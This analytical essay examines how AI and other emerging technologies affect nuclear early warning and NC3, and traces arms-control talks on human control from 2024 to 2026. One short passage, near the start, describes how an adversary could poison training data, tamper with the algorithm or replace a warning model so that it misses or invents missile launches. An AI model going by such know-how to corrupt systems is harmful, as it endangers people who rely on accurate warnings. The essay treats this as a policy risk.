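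If the AI reports a missile that does not exist, staff following the slower procedure have four minutes to compare satellite and radar data, and they may find the mistake. Under the faster procedure, the false report reaches the leader three minutes sooner, with a countdown of 3.9 minutes. If the leader spends that time on further checks, AI has still helped. But a leader who treats the AI's assessment as final loses the three minutes in which the staff might have caught the error. The benefit of AI therefore depends as much on the procedure around it as on its speed.

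False alarms matter so much because real attacks are so rare. If a system produced a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and a real attack came on one day in 100,000, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real attack. These rates are invented too, but in the late 1970s technical errors several times made it look as if the United States was under large-scale attack. Durkalec and colleagues note that American commanders held a series of conferences before deciding what to do. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty judged the report false. That error came from satellites, not from radar as Pogrebna and colleagues say.

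An enemy could also cause such errors deliberately. Ellison and colleagues describe how an attacker could insert mislabelled examples into the data used to train a system, tamper with the algorithm, or break in and replace the whole model. The attacker might want the system to miss a real launch or report a launch that never happened.

### The case against the grouping, and for it

The example shows the category's main weakness. Asking whether EDTs lengthen or shorten warning time produces no useful answer, because late detection shortens it and faster assessment lengthens it. Even for AI alone, the direction of the effect depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether anyone checks it.

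The technologies also differ in maturity, as the STO recognised. Durkalec and colleagues report that most experts did not expect useful quantum computers by 2030, and Ellison and colleagues considered directed-energy weapons too immature to judge firmly how they would affect stability. A government that planned for all EDTs as one trend could easily spend too much effort on distant problems at the expense of present ones.

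AI itself needs to be divided further by use, because an argument about one use may not apply to the others. In NC3, AI can change how quickly and accurately a state recognises an attack. In intelligence and targeting, it can help find mobile launchers or submarines, which would threaten a rival's second-strike capability even if neither country used AI in NC3. In conventional weapons, its effect on nuclear risk is less direct. For example, autonomous drones might damage a radar that also serves the nuclear forces, or bring one side so close to defeat that its leader considers using nuclear weapons.

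The best reply is that real crises combine technologies, as the STO argued about military technology in general. AI may find a mobile missile launcher in satellite images, but this is of little use if the launcher moves before a weapon arrives. A hypersonic missile may arrive in time, but only if someone knows where to aim it. Together they could threaten a launcher that neither could threaten alone, and a cyberattack on the warning system could make the attack harder to notice. Only 24 per cent of the HCSS respondents gave AI a high score for a disarming first strike. Ellison and colleagues explain this by calling AI auxiliary to physical attack, but an auxiliary technology can still supply something the attack needs, such as the launcher's location.

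Other effects do not depend on any particular technology, so a broad category is reasonable for studying them. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that more states are acquiring non-nuclear weapons that may achieve what once required nuclear ones, and that these weapons may make leaders less rational in a crisis. They also think rivals may be able to restore the balance with the same technologies, although it is not yet clear how.

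But neither the launcher example nor the warning-time example needs all nine of NATO's areas. Each starts with a specific question, such as whether a launcher would survive or how many minutes a leader would have left, and brings in the technologies that affect the answer. The launcher example includes cyber operations, which NATO does not list, and can mostly omit new materials. This method produces testable claims by combining the ELN's concern for interactions with the HCSS's attention to mechanisms.

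SIPRI (2026) similarly recommends that nuclear-armed states systematically map how a crisis could escalate across several domains, and that they include non-nuclear states in the work. One of its cases is Ukraine's June 2025 attack deep inside Russia, which used cheap drones against nuclear-capable bombers.

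## Arms-control talks single out AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2019 Stoltenberg expected NATO's roadmap to help its members think about arms control for new technologies. In talks between 2024 and 2026, diplomats at the United Nations (UN) and the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI on its own rather than NATO's list as a whole, and some of them focused on AI's use in NC3.

### Why the list makes a poor agenda

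Negotiators need to check that the other side is keeping its word, and some technologies make this much harder than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. They look instead at how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and at how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy.

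If the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, inspectors can spot a violation from a distance or on a short visit. If they look alike, inspectors must come closer, and they may then learn about much more than the item they came to check. This risk is greater when the technology is built into many weapons and businesses. Agreement is therefore hardest when the versions are difficult to distinguish and the technology is widely integrated, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than the host would accept.

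By this measure hypersonic missiles are fairly easy to deal with. They have little civilian use, and they are large enough for inspectors to count. In 2019 Russia showed its Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle to American inspectors under New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. New START did not cover shorter-range hypersonic missiles, and it expired in February 2026, but the inspection suggests that verifying such weapons is feasible.

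AI software is difficult to cover in an arms-control agreement because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and because inspections would reveal military secrets. A program that counts lorries in satellite images for a logistics company could, with further training, search for mobile missile launchers, and the computers running it would look the same. To find out what it does, inspectors would have to examine the model, its training data and the systems connected to it, and would also learn what the state's satellites can see and what it knows about its rival's forces. After they left, the owner could change the software or copy it to another site. Inspectors could count large data centres, but they could not learn from this whether any of the software was part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

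One advantage of a broad agenda is that a state that leads in hypersonic missiles but trails in AI could accept limits on the missiles in return for limits on AI. But such a bargain works only if each side can verify both limits, and neither can easily verify limits on AI.

Most of the AI commitments that governments have discussed for nuclear forces since 2024 are promises about conduct, which are relatively simple to make. A government can declare, without admitting inspectors, that people will always decide on nuclear use, but its rivals then have to take its word for it.

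### The first commitments, in 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or propose a way to verify it. The commitment was also easy to make, since a leader has little reason to want a machine to take this decision. Still, it gave other governments a text to cite, and the UN General Assembly cited it a year later.

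Diplomats at the UN had long discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons. SIPRI dates the interest in wider military uses to 2023, when the international REAIM summits on responsible military AI also began. The Netherlands and South Korea then introduced resolution 79/239, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 as its first on military AI in general. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

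The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and gives every member a vote, approved the draft by 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

### Resolution 80/23 on AI in NC3

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In it, member states warn that AI could weaken human oversight, leave less time to act and produce false or misleading outputs, and that this could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

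The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that put this into practice and rule out systems that start nuclear decisions by themselves. It also asks these states to report voluntarily on what they have done, without prejudice to national security. The Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and it put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

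None of this, including the demand, is legally binding. The request for published policies may apply to only five of the nine nuclear-armed countries, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines "nuclear-weapon States" in a way that covers only those five.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

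Of the 44 abstentions, 41 came from states without nuclear weapons, so the vote only partly fits the familiar divide that RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sees between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained in committee. It cited the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

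RSIS also summarises the reasons nuclear-armed states gave. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the matter until the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond NC3 and to recognise that nuclear-armed states manage and disclose their systems differently.

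The Western objection is accurate about the text, since the Assembly mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and leaves out the benefits for NC3 that Saltini found. But this is a weak reason to vote against the resolution, because the demand would still allow any use of AI in NC3 that people control and oversee.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States were the only NATO members to vote against. The UN's account does not name the states that abstained, so it does not show how many of the other 29 allies voted in favour, abstained or were absent. NATO's principles of responsible use gave the allies little guidance, since the published versions do not mention nuclear weapons.

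### Why the nuclear text won less support

On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, a broader text on military AI that followed up on the 2024 resolution. Its main practical step was to convene informal talks in Geneva.

| Resolution | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | NATO members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024, committee vote) | Military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | None |
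| 80/58 (2025) | Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States |
| 80/23 (2025) | AI in NC3 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, United Kingdom, United States |

The American votes reveal little about nuclear policy, because the United States objected to international control of AI and would probably have voted against 80/23 whatever its provisions on nuclear forces. It had supported the 2024 resolution, but by late 2025 it opposed even the milder of the two new texts. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation warned that 80/58 could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. Arms Control Today's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes an American representative who had told the UN that September, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert such control.

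The votes of France and the United Kingdom are more informative, because the two countries neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it. They voted against resolution 80/23 even though it cites their own policy of human control.

The more likely explanation is that 80/23 challenged the nuclear-armed states. In 80/58 the Assembly invited governments to a discussion, but in 80/23 it made a demand and asked for published doctrine on some of the most secret systems a state has. This could also explain some of the abstentions by countries under American nuclear protection, which may have agreed with the principle but not wanted to vote against the United States. Another possible explanation is that 80/23 was too narrow, but then states should have complained about what it left out, and among the reasons RSIS reports, only Pakistan's clearly fits.

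The two explanations are hard to separate completely because any resolution about NC3 concerns a small group of powerful states. A mildly worded text on the same subject would be a better test, and the 2026 NPT conference came close to providing one.

### What must stay under human control

The governments also meant different things by human control. The difference is clearest for software that analyses sensor data and reports a nuclear attack, but leaves a president to decide whether to respond.

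| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover the warning software? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| France, United Kingdom and United States, 2026 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if its report is critical to the decision |
| Resolution 80/23 | NC3 systems, including those with AI | Yes |

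Under the US-China formula, a state could let AI do all the analysis as long as a person gave the order. That person might see only the machine's conclusion, like the duty officer in the Soviet Perimeter system. The formula used by the three Western powers is stricter because it also covers the information that reaches the leader, but each government would judge for itself which actions are "critical".

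Resolution 80/23 has the widest scope, but "oversight" could mean anything from approving each alert to reviewing the software once a year. RSIS lists among the open questions how to define control and oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable for systems that states keep secret. Besides the reason they gave, the Western powers may have opposed 80/23 because control over whole systems is a larger commitment than control over critical actions.

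### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) commit to pursuing disarmament. The parties review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt conclusions by consensus, so a single government can often get a sentence removed.

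At the review in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, states with and without nuclear weapons supported human control. The British delegate, who also spoke for France and the United States, told a committee that the ultimate decision on nuclear use "should never be delegated to artificial intelligence", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Belgium, a NATO member that had not voted against 80/23, asked for "meaningful human involvement in nuclear decision-making". Chile wanted effective human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. South Korea urged all nuclear-weapon states to make or renew a commitment on decisions about nuclear use.

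The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated his first draft on 6 May. In it, he called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times and for measures against risks such as interference with command and control. Many states supported the wording on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), but several thought the draft did too little about AI in NC3. Some also wanted it to explicitly require human control over decisions on nuclear use. By the third draft, Rev. 2, Viet had added language on reducing the risks of AI.

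The passage disappeared on 21 May, the day before the conference ended. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) compared Rev. 3 with Rev. 2 and found that Viet had replaced all explicit language on human control with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", one item in a list of ways to reduce risk. The new wording remained in the final draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

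Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) instead lists the AI passage among the cuts made in the final draft on 22 May. Elbahtimy's date is more convincing, because Elbahtimy had already quoted the replacement text on 21 May.

Rauf reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) also reports that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary. Much of the bargaining took place in private, so other governments may have let Russia object for them. But Russia had also voted against all three Assembly resolutions, which makes the account plausible. If it is right, the Western powers cared about the strength of the wording, since they accepted a call for human control after rejecting a demand for it, while Russia opposed even the milder version.

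The change also shows how a broad category can help negotiators avoid a commitment. States could accept "emerging technologies" because the phrase named no particular technology and the sentence required only discussion. The specific references to AI and human control would have placed nuclear-weapon states under at least a political obligation to act.

The conference failed mainly over paragraph 15 of the final draft, not over AI. The paragraph stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it, and also objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage on the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not submit the document for adoption.

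Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also treats Iran as the main cause, but says disputes over North Korea or the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine might have had the same result. The review was the third in a row to end without agreement, and the next is due in 2031. Even if the parties had adopted the final draft, it would not have committed anyone to human control.

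### Geneva and the US-China summits

The talks arranged under resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such meeting under UN auspices. Most of the discussion was about conventional warfare, but many participants stressed that people, not machines, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants reached no consensus.

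The United States and China returned to AI at two summits that autumn. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after the September meeting, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help if one side's software caused a false alarm, but it does not restrict what either side may build.

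In November, President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

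If Bessent's account is right, the leaders went beyond the 2024 commitment by including all military decisions. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because a person can be involved in a decision that software has already largely made. Until the two governments publish something more precise, the sentence from Lima remains the clearer commitment on nuclear weapons.
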